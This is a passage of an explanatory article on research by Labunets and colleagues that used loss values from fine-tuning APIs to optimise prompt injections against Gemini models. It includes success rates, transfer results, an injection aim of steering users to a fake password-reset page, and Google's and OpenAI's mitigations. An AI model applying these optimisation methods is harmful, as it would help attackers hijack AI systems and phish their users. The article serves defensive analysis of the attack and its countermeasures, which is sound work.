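| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The search with random numbers did surprisingly well, probably because it still tried 45 versions of each injection and kept the most successful. This selection needs only the model's text responses. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, selection accounts for 16.3 points of the improvement over the original injections, and the reported loss adds another 21.5. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, the figures are 18.8 and 20.7.

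The two searches didn't run for the same length of time. For each injection, the random search took about 15 minutes, while the search using the reported loss took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. An attacker without the loss could have spent those hours trying many more versions, which might have narrowed the gap between the two.

Labunets and colleagues report that their attacks transfer well between Gemini models, but so do attacks found with random numbers instead of the loss. For injections optimised on 1.5 Flash, the advantage of using the loss shrinks from 21.5 points on that model to between 0.5 and 5 points on the others. Injections optimised on 1.0 Pro keep an advantage of about 11 points on the two 1.5 models. Much of the benefit of using the loss therefore comes from fitting the injection to one particular model. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed over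 80% of the injections from each search, and the researchers suggest that it may be better at following instructions, including injected ones.

Success also depended on the attacker's aim. Injections designed to send users to a fake password-reset page worked only about 10% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro. Google's tests of 1.5 Flash used 15 million queries and internal access, but had success rates of 0% to 9%. In those tests, Google searched for a single string that would work across many cases, which is harder than optimising each injection separately.

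### Google's response and the cost to developers

The researchers told Google about the attack in November 2024. In April 2025, Google set a higher minimum learning rate and required batches of at least four examples, so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to a single input. OpenAI had introduced its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the researchers had prepared a report for the company.

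Labunets and colleagues argue that such limits are unlikely to work as a general solution, because developers need control over training. Small learning rates often make training more stable, and the best rate depends on the dataset. But the attack worked at rates so low that changing them had no effect on the reported losses, so the model was learning practically nothing. A provider could rule out those rates without harming ordinary developers. Google's minimum of 0.001 is far higher and might exclude some useful rates. Larger batches also prevent developers from seeing which single example produces an unusually high loss.

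The original target no longer exists. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the API has had no model available for fine-tuning since Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Google still offers fine-tuning on its business platform. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples and says customers can scale the learning rate. It also lists the training loss at each step as an available metric, but the metrics section names only Gemini 2.0 Flash. No one appears to have published a test of whether these newer services reveal enough to guide an attack.

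### What an attacker loses without the loss

Loss values help an attacker most when the attack is far from success. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of the attacker's chosen output from one in a billion to one in a million. An attacker who can see the loss fall from 20.7 to 13.8 knows to keep the change. An attacker who sees only the responses, and reads 100 for each prompt, will almost certainly see no success with either and can't tell which prompt is better. Withholding the loss therefore prevents attacks that depend on many small improvements to an unlikely output, unless the attacker can find another signal.

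Withholding loss information helps less when the attack already succeeds some of the time. The original injections worked on 27.5% of attempts against Gemini 1.5 Flash, often enough for an attacker to compare versions of an injection by counting successes. Other attacks that use only a model's text responses also succeed, and transfer attacks from models with public weights remain possible.

Withholding token probabilities hurts honest users, who rely on them to judge how confident a model is. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had to stop using them after switching to GPT-5 mini asked for another way to score confidence. Developers can send the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree, but they then pay for several responses.
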